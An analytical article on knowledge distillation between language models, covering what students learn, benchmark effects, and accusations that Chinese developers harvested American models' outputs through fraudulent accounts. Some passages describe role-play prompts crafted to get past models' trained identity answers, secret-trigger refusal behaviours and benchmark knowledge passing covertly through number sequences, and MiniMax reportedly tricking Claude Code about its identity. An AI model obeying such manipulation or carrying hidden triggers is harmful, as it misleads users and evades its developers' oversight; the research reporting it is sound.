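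Lambert points to another benefit for Chinese developers, which have money but can't freely buy advanced chips. By paying API fees, they can run a rival's model on the rival's hardware. He calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, and one that also lets customers pay as they go instead of committing to a large cluster. On this view, $2 million of API use may be worth considerably more than $2 million to a developer that can't spend the money on GPUs.

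### What the student does not pick up

Maths scores give a flattering picture of the R1 students. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B student alongside Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5 32B, which comes from the same base model:

| | Alibaba's version | DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 24.1 | 69.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
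| Science questions (GPQA) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The student improved enormously in maths, logic and programming, barely changed in factual recall and did far worse in chat. DeepSeek started from the base model, so the student had no chat training from Alibaba to forget, but it did not learn the skill from DeepSeek's examples either. By DeepSeek's measurement, the 671B base scored 62.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the same examples. R1 then rose to 87.6 in its final round of RL. DeepSeek had already collected the examples by then, so the student could not learn that improvement from them.

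*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) offers a possible reason why facts transfer so poorly. It describes fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter base model on reasoning traces that all ended in wrong answers, then testing it on the same questions. A student that had memorised the traces would have repeated the errors, but the model's accuracy rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached with correct traces. The student had apparently learned a way of working from the traces and ignored much of their content.

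The R1 student also struggles to retrieve facts its base model may already contain. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that the 32B student did worse than a comparable reasoning model on three tests of stored knowledge, and in several cases worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. It would write "Wait" and then stick to its first guess, copying the appearance of reconsidering much as the ChatGPT imitations of 2023 had copied the appearance of a good answer. The study attributes this behavior to the lack of trial and error in the student's training.

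Whether distillation hurts recall seems to depend on the training stage. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) compares students that match a teacher's probabilities with students that only predict the next token. During pretraining, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. During mid-training, a later stage on more selective data, it improved reasoning but never recall. With larger teachers, the loss of recall shrank or disappeared after further training without a teacher. A follower can therefore recover some of the lost recall, but a rival's API doesn't supply the probabilities that improved recall during pretraining.

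Ordinary benchmarks miss other losses entirely. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's score and still differ in how well it judges its own certainty, copes with unusual inputs or recovers from its own mistakes. In one study he cites, researchers rewrote programming inputs in ways that should not have changed a model's answer, and found that distilled code models differed from their teachers in up to 62% of cases that accuracy scores had missed. That figure is a maximum from specialised models, so it does not show how large the gap usually is.

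*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) tested whether a judge model, given a teacher's and a student's answers to the same prompt, could identify the teacher's. For a Qwen pair, the judge was right about 66% of the time before the student trained on the teacher's text and 58% afterwards; chance would give 50%. The remaining differences were most visible in formatting, technical questions and slightly altered prompts. Hasan trained only a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning might have brought the student closer to the teacher.

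### Scores that flatter the student

Three-quarters of R1's fine-tuning examples were in maths and programming, and four of the five benchmarks DeepSeek reported for its students tested the same two subjects. That focus is reasonable for building a reasoning model, but the narrow tests make the students look better than a broader set would. Epoch AI raises the suspicion that distilled models are "benchmaxxed", or optimised for particular benchmarks. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them appear somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

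AIME 2025 offers one check for overfitting to older problems, because it took place after DeepSeek had released the students and nobody could have trained them on its problems. R1 fell only from 79.8 to 75. The 32B student fell from 70.3 to 56.3 in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, and the 7B student fell from 55.5 in DeepSeek's tests to 38.0 in Guha and colleagues' tests. A harder exam would hurt weaker models more, so the students' larger drops don't by themselves show overfitting. If the new problems took a third more steps, the earlier calculation would put R1 at 74, the 32B student at 63 and the 7B student at 46. Both students scored six to eight points below these predictions, or about two problems out of 30. Such a small shortfall could come from overfitting or from chance.

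A student may even inherit a benchmark advantage that its developer didn't seek. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned teachers on benchmark questions and then had them write unrelated text: either sequences of numbers or answers to general requests. They trained students on that text alone. As a control, they repeated the process with a teacher that had not seen the benchmark. The results for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student were:

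| Text the student trained on | GPQA, ordinary teacher | GPQA, benchmark-trained teacher | ARC, ordinary teacher | ARC, benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 28.3 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Answers to general requests | 26.3 | 31.3 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

Before training, the student scored 26.3 on GPQA and 50.0 on ARC, a set of school science questions. The teacher had trained on the GPQA test questions themselves, so the student's gain on that benchmark is leaked benchmark knowledge. For ARC, the teacher had trained only on separate practice questions, so the student may have gained some real skill. The GPQA effect from number sequences is only three questions out of 198, but the ARC effect is hard to dismiss. A developer that searched its training data for copies of test questions would find none.

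This danger is probably smaller between rivals, whose models normally don't share a base model. Earlier research that Mansurov and colleagues cite found that hidden traits pass through number sequences only when teacher and student have the same base model. A student could still learn benchmark knowledge from the content of text about science or maths.

The same experiments show that training on text can fail to pass on a behaviour. Teachers trained to refuse any request containing a secret trigger did so at least 99% of the time, but students trained on their text refused these requests at most 3% of the time. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on general requests refused between 19% and 85.5% of the time. A behaviour that appears only under rare conditions seldom shows up in sampled text, so a follower who sees only text is likely to miss it.

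### When a student can pass its teacher

A student model trained only on its teacher's outputs rarely outperforms the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found students with a lower loss than their teachers, but in those cases strong students were learning from weak teachers, and a rival trying to catch up is in the opposite position.

A follower can gain more by selecting which of the teacher's outputs to train on. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on a single attempt, but it solves 90% of them at least once in 64 attempts. A follower that can check answers could collect those rare successes and train on them, so its examples would be better than the teacher's typical work. It could also combine several teachers, each strong in a different subject. In both cases, the improvement comes from the follower's own ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

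The follower can improve the student further with its own RL. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists results from teams that continued training DeepSeek's students with RL. On AIME 2024, the best 1.5B model rose from 28.9 to 43.1, the best 7B model from 55.5 to 69.8, and a 32B model from 72.6 to 79.7. The 32B model practically matched R1 on that exam with less than a twentieth of its parameters, but it scored 69.0 on AIME 2025, below R1's 75.

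Lambert thinks it is unlikely but possible for a follower relying on distillation to overtake the leader. He cites Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed its teacher, Opus. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could use unreleased versions of Opus. A follower has to wait until the leader releases a model, and by then the leader may be training the next one.

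## The accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers named the teacher model. The Chinese companies accused of distilling American models have not named a teacher, and the best evidence against them is in account records that only their competitors can see.

### OpenAI's claims after R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled GPT models to train both, the South China Morning Post reported, citing the Financial Times. According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, which Microsoft believed were linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI also said that it and Microsoft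 had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The dates fit, since text collected in late 2024 could have gone into R1 and perhaps into the last stages of V3. But heavy use of an account shows only that somebody obtained a lot of text. A company may also use a rival's model to compare its answers with those of its own model, or to help write software. Nolan (2025) pointed out in Fortune that OpenAI would find it hard to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

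OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its best reasoning model at the time, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected o1's traces to train R1. Nolan suggests that o1's visible answers, which also went step by step, could have been enough to help train a rival. Allouah and colleagues later found that student models learn a good deal from summaries of reasoning, which makes this plausible.

### What DeepSeek denied

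DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) again attributes the model's reasoning to trial and error on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

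That denial covers only reasoning examples. For other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions, DeepSeek trained R1 partly on examples reused from V3's fine-tuning data. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds that DeepSeek did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last part of V3's pretraining. That statement doesn't cover V3's fine-tuning, and neither statement covers Anthropic's or Google's models. DeepSeek could therefore have fine-tuned V3 on GPT's answers to everyday questions without contradicting anything it told the referees.

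DeepSeek is more specific about R1's first reasoning examples, which it made by rewriting R1-Zero's output. The company wanted R1 to reason in the first person because users find that more engaging, and it had people check the rewritten examples. Outsiders can't verify this account without the data, but it is credible. R1-Zero already scored nearly as well as R1 on AIME, so DeepSeek had little need for another company's reasoning traces.

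The answers in V3's web data that OpenAI's models wrote complicate any attempt to detect distillation from the outside. People post such answers on forums, in blogs and in code repositories, and crawlers collect them without identifying who wrote them. A model can therefore pick up ChatGPT's phrases, and even its name, even if its developer has never had an OpenAI account.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

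Some Chinese models call themselves ChatGPT or Claude when a user asks who made them, which looks like evidence that they were trained on those models' outputs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, turned this into a test. They started with 50 prompts asking about a model's developer, partners, technology and location. A program then placed the questions in role-play and other scenarios meant to get past the model's trained answer, and kept varying the versions that worked. On the strict measure, an attempt counted if the model falsely claimed to be another known model.

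DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers in 25% of attempts, R1 in 29% and Alibaba's Qwen-Max in 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the program searched for prompts that produced such answers. When Lee and colleagues counted only answers that contained identity-related words after a prompt that had none, the rates fell to 7% for V3 and 5% for R1.

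The same researchers also tested base models, with results that weaken the case against DeepSeek:

| Model | Base model | Version fine-tuned for chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 28.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 29% |

Meta's 70B base model claimed a false identity about as often as R1. Lee and colleagues think base models pick up such claims from other models' outputs on the public internet. Fine-tuning then teaches a chatbot its own name, and the Qwen2.5 figures show how completely this can remove the problem. DeepSeek's chat models did about as badly as Alibaba's Qwen-Max and much worse than the Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models in the table. The test can't show whether V3 and R1 learned the wrong name from GPT answers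 in their fine-tuning data or DeepSeek just spent little effort on teaching them the right one.

Checking a model's answers about its origin can also fail to reveal that it learned from a rival. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet its answers mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer. The strict measure counted neither answer. Microsoft had apparently curated the training examples about the model's identity. A developer that wanted to hide distillation could do the same by searching its training data for "ChatGPT" and "Claude".

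A false claim of identity is stronger evidence when web text is an unlikely source. The effect of any piece of evidence on the odds that a developer distilled a rival is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if it distilled) / P(evidence if it did not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, but so do 60% of models trained only on web text. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a model was fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers should raise that estimate only to 60% after it calls itself ChatGPT. If 50% of models fine-tuned on Claude's answers call themselves Claude, compared with 5% of the others, the ratio is 10, and the same initial estimate should rise to 91% for a model that calls itself Claude.

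Lee and colleagues' result for Qwen-Max deserves more attention than their result for DeepSeek, because Claude's text was probably much rarer on the web than ChatGPT's in 2024. Of the answers in which Qwen-Max gave a false identity, 32% referred to Claude. Typically, the model refused to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT.

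Lambert also takes such claims as a sign of real distillation. He explains that fine-tuning teaches a model clusters of words that often occur together, which then turn up in its answers. He thinks the habit comes mainly from training on reasoning that the follower extracted from the API against the provider's intentions. Lambert doubts that distillation explains the quality of Chinese models, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its use.

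### Answers that resemble GPT's

Lee and colleagues' second test measures how closely a model's answers resemble those of GPT-4o. They gave the models general questions, maths problems and prompts from ShareGPT, and a judge model rated how similar each answer was to GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar).

| Model | Average similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
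| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |

DeepSeek-V3 resembles GPT-4o slightly more than Phi-4 does, and Phi-4 did train on GPT's text. This looks damning until one turns to the reasoning models. There the researchers used maths problems only, and o1-preview as the model for comparison:

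| Model | Similarity to o1-preview | Similarity to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.68 | |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 4.67 | |
| OpenAI's o1 | 4.50 | |
| Gemini 2.0 in its thinking mode | 4.43 | |
| R1's 32B student | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| R1's 1.5B student | | 3.25 |

R1 scored as more similar to o1-preview than OpenAI's own o1 did. But the 32B student, which DeepSeek openly trained on 800,000 examples produced for R1, scored only 3.77 for similarity to R1 and nearly as much for similarity to o1-preview. Gemini's score for similarity to o1-preview was far higher than the student's score for similarity to R1. A model can therefore score high without distillation, or get a middling score despite known distillation.

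Shared conventions probably explain part of R1's result. To prepare R1's first examples, DeepSeek instructed a language model to turn the working into a clean solution with the key steps, standard mathematical typesetting and a boxed final answer. Any two models that write up competition problems this way will look alike to a judge.

Lee and colleagues tried to validate the test by fine-tuning a 7B Qwen model on the data from their own evaluation. Its similarity score on the general questions was 3.55 after one pass through the data and 4.22 after three. This shows that the score rises when a model has trained on answers to the test's own questions. In a real case, the suspected model would have trained on other questions, and the testers would not know which ones.

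### The providers' own records

More accusations followed in February 2026. OpenAI repeated its charges against DeepSeek in a 12 February letter to the House Select Committee on China. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had reached it through resellers.

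| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | coding and the use of tools |

DeepSeek, the company with the most famous model, thus accounts for by far the smallest share. Its 150,000 exchanges equal less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to fine-tune R1, and many of the exchanges had other purposes, such as grading. A small number could still matter, since Muennighoff and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with 1,000 traces. But Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges and does not connect them with R1, so its report doesn't settle the previous year's dispute.

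Anthropic had to establish who controlled the accounts and what they wanted the text for. To show who controlled them, it cites internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is the strongest kind of evidence in the dispute, because training on AI-written text found on the web wouldn't explain the accounts. But outsiders can't check it, since Anthropic published only its conclusions and one prompt that approximates those it had seen.

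The accounts belonged to large pools. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspected distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's totals therefore depend on how well it identified the requests that came from the Chinese developers. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could also reach, so Anthropic could not have identified most of them by volume alone.

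The content of the requests is better evidence of their purpose. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. It's hard to see why anyone would want that at scale except to train a model. Rubric grading is more ambiguous, because developers also use strong models to grade their own models' answers in ordinary evaluations. Anthropic also describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill.

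Anthropic was able to watch MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch proves little by itself, because a reseller's ordinary customers would also be keen to try a new model. Together with the repetitive prompts, though, it fits a company that was collecting the best text available.

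Anthropic has a stake in how people read these findings. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it uses the report to argue that Chinese progress does not show those restrictions are failing. This does not make the account records false, but it is a reason to separate them from Anthropic's view of how useful the text was to its rivals. Stan (2026) notes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that Anthropic has since accused Alibaba as well.

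### The American government takes up the charge

In April 2026 the White House adopted the companies' complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign actors, mainly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. He warned that they could release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, in a cable that also mentioned Moonshot and MiniMax. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

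The most detailed list of charges followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The entry for Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

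| Company | Period | American models | Purpose according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | reasoning, writing, legal work, tasks with several steps |
| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 or earlier | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | software engineering, maths, fine-tuning, RL |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | software engineering, customer service, images |
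| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | reasoning, software engineering, RL |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, versions of GPT-5 | coding, tasks with several steps |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, not just a supplement to it. The number of requests alone can't support that claim, because it doesn't show how much the text improved the models or what else went into them. The agencies state what each company took and why, but they don't publish the supporting records. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times complains that the advisory offers no evidence at all.

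Some of the entries mix distillation with other conduct. The agencies note that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software. That may breach Anthropic's terms, but using a product to write code is different from training a model on its answers. They also report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, which is harder to explain as normal use. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt, so obtaining its text requires no false account.

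### Dates that do not fit

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Several of those models did not exist by mid-2025. DeepSeek has released several versions of V3 and R1 under similar names, so the question is whether the later versions explain the list:

| Period | American models on DeepSeek's list | DeepSeek releases |
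|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December), R1 (January) |
| February to June 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | V3-0324 (March), R1-0528 (May) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1 (August), V3.2-Exp (September) |
| October to December 2025 | | V3.2 (December) |

(The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", match no OpenAI product exactly. They may refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

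The later versions solve part of the problem. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 for the May update of R1, for example. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, on the same day as DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp. Of the versions in the table, only December's V3.2 could realistically have been trained on Sonnet 4.5's outputs. The agencies' list makes sense if they count V3.2 as V3, but then their period is wrong by several months. If the period is right, at least GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 don't belong on the list.

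The entry for MiniMax has a similar discrepancy. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. A later release in the M2 series could explain this discrepancy.

These look like mistakes by people who combined several sources and were careless about versions. They don't show that the underlying records are false. But readers can't see those records, so errors in the details they can check make the advisory somewhat less credible. Readers have particular reason to be wary of using it as evidence about the original R1, which could have learned from at most three of the twelve models on the list.

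The agencies' comment on cost reflects the same confusion. They call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. That figure covers the final training run of the original V3, so nothing DeepSeek took from the 2025 models could have changed it. At the earlier assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens from GPT-4o would have added only $200,000, or less than 4% of the published figure. The figure leaves out much larger costs for DeepSeek's experiments, staff and hardware, as the company's critics had pointed out in January 2025. The agencies may mean what OpenAI spent to develop the teacher model, but no developer includes a rival's research budget in its own training costs.

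### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5

The agencies also claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models. Lambert had already written that, given the timeline, Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher model for K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. A follower can collect text from a new model within days, and MiniMax's quick switch shows that at least one company was ready to do so. Fine-tuning is also fast. Ai2's schedule for Olmo 3, a much smaller model than K3, left about nine days for everything after pretraining. So a late addition to K3's training was possible. But Lambert argues that much of the work comes after the first round of fine-tuning, and a developer can't redo all of it in the last few weeks before a release.

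Both claims may be true. Moonshot could have collected a lot of Fable 5's text to use for K3 but gained little from it in the model it released. The agencies don't say how many tokens Moonshot collected, when it collected them, or which stage of training used them. Lambert has no access to Moonshot's accounts and is judging from release dates and his own experience of building models. His argument is better evidence about the effect on K3, but the agencies are better placed to know whether Moonshot gathered the data.

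### How the companies and Beijing responded

The six companies did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the advisory, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models*. DeepSeek's statements about R1 therefore remain the most specific denial from any accused developer, and they concern only OpenAI's models.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September. In the translation published in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson calls the accusations baseless and without legal basis. The ministry describes distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accuses the US government of treating the interests of a few companies as a matter of national security. It threatens countermeasures if the United States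 uses the issue to suppress Chinese developers, but also offers talks between the two governments.

Most of this reply defends the practice. The spokesperson does not deny, company by company, that the developers bought access through resellers or trained on what they obtained. The ministry also objects to "unfair terms" in American user agreements, meaning broad geographical restrictions. That complaint would be irrelevant if the ministry thought nobody in China had broken those terms. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance", which is closer to a substantive denial.

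The legal part of the ministry's objection has some merit. No court has settled how far the law protects a model's answers, and the agencies base their accusation of unauthorised access largely on the providers' terms of use.

### Western developers do it too

The ministry accuses Washington of a double standard, since American developers' own reports show that they extensively distil Chinese models. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. But the Chinese developers had published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic tries to keep Claude out of China altogether. The comparison shows that American companies consider distillation legitimate, but not that they would accept it for their own closed models or that Nvidia had to deceive anyone.

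Microsoft also openly trained Phi-4 on OpenAI's outputs, but the two companies are so close that Microsoft hardly counts as a rival acting without permission.

A closer parallel is xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, which makes Grok. Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's closed models, which OpenAI's terms generally forbid competitors to do. Engadget's report of the admission relies on OpenAI's announcement that it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI has every reason to publicise the admission, but a statement in court by the accused company's owner is firmer evidence than an analyst's reading of account records.

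The agencies still list Grok only as a victim. Grok's history also complicates the search for traces of distillation, because a model trained on its answers might pick up habits that Grok had learned from GPT. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts and evading a ban on access from China, as well as training on its outputs. Nothing in Musk's reported admission suggests that xAI, as an American customer, needed to do either of the first two.

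## What distillation does to the length of a lead

Account records can show how much text a follower collected, but not how much sooner its next model was ready as a result. Estimating that requires comparing how far behind the follower is with how far behind it would have been without the text.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Researchers can use the index to measure a lead in points, or a lag in months by counting back to when a leader's model first reached the follower's score.

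Epoch AI used the index to estimate the lag of open-weight models in October 2025, and has since added a newer estimate and one for Chinese models. Its *Open-weight models* lists two narrower tests, one of computer security and one of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimate from cyber tasks, according to NDTV.

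| Followers | Test | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Chinese models | ECI | since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models | furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
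| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates for open-weight and Chinese models differ partly because they cover different developers. Meta's open models count only towards the open-weight estimate. The Chinese average also includes 2023, when Chinese developers were much further behind.

Epoch AI calculates the open-weight lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available that day and finding the last date on which no model in the world was significantly better. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day it was released. If no better open model had followed, its lag would have passed six months by the end of May.

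The published average of four months uses a looser rule. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counts an open model as matching an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, as in the Kimi example, the average would be six months.

Even six months may underestimate the lead. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. The seven-month lead on furniture assembly, which few developers would think to train for, is consistent with this. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index covers only models with enough public scores.

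A lag in months also leaves out how much the leader has improved in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after only 3.4 months, but by then Claude Fable 5 was at 60.

### How much Kimi K3 closed the gap

Before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials in Washington had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That April, the US government's AI testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking based on people's votes, and it cost 40% less.

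In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5, but argues that K3 had not fully caught up. The 37 days would be a lag only if K3 had matched Fable 5. K3 scored lower on Epoch AI's index, with 158 to Fable 5's 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition with China.

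Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate of its own was about 15. The five-point gap then converts to

12 × 5/14 = 4.3 months, or 12 × 5/15 = 4.0 months.

Release dates give a similar estimate. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, came out on 5 March, a little over four months before K3. GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, came out on 23 April, just under three months before K3. Differences of a point or less mean little, because Epoch AI's scores shift as it adds data. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scores 144.6 in one edition of the index and 146.5 in another.

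The average gap of eight points earlier in 2026 equals six and a half to seven months by the same conversion. K3 therefore cut the American lead by about two and a half months, to about four.

### Why copying takes months

A follower that does nothing except copy still needs time. Its lag behind the leader, counted from the day the leader finishes a model, is

lag = time the leader keeps the model private + time to collect text + time to train + time to test and release

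Epoch AI suggests three months for a new training run. The other durations in the table are invented but plausible. The second column describes a follower that already has a good base model and only fine-tunes it on the new text.

| Months | New training run | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps the model private | 2 | 2 |
| Follower collects text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follower trains | 3 | 0.5 |
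| Follower tests and releases | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Lag** | **6** | **3.5** |
| Lag counted from the leader's release | 4 | 1.5 |

A rival can start collecting outputs almost as soon as a model is released. MiniMax, for example, moved much of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The last row corresponds to what Epoch AI and AISI measure. They can only date a model from its release, so they miss the time before that when only the leader had it.

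Kimi K3 followed Fable 5 by 1.2 months, less than even the fine-tuning column allows. Even if Moonshot added some of Fable 5's text late in training, K3 probably reached 158 mostly through older teachers and Moonshot's own work.

The table assumes that the student becomes as good as its teacher. If the student falls s points short, and the leader gains g points a year, the shortfall adds 12 × s/g months to the student's lag. At the current rate, a student that ends up two points below its teacher is another 1.7 months behind.

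Meanwhile, the leader gains another 4.7 points in the four months between its release and the follower's, so even a perfect copy is 4.7 points behind when it appears. The lag then grows until the follower's next release. If the follower released a new model every four months, the lag would range from four to eight months and average six. Faster copying shortens the cycle, but a follower that could collect outputs, train and release instantly would still be behind by however long the leader had kept its model private.

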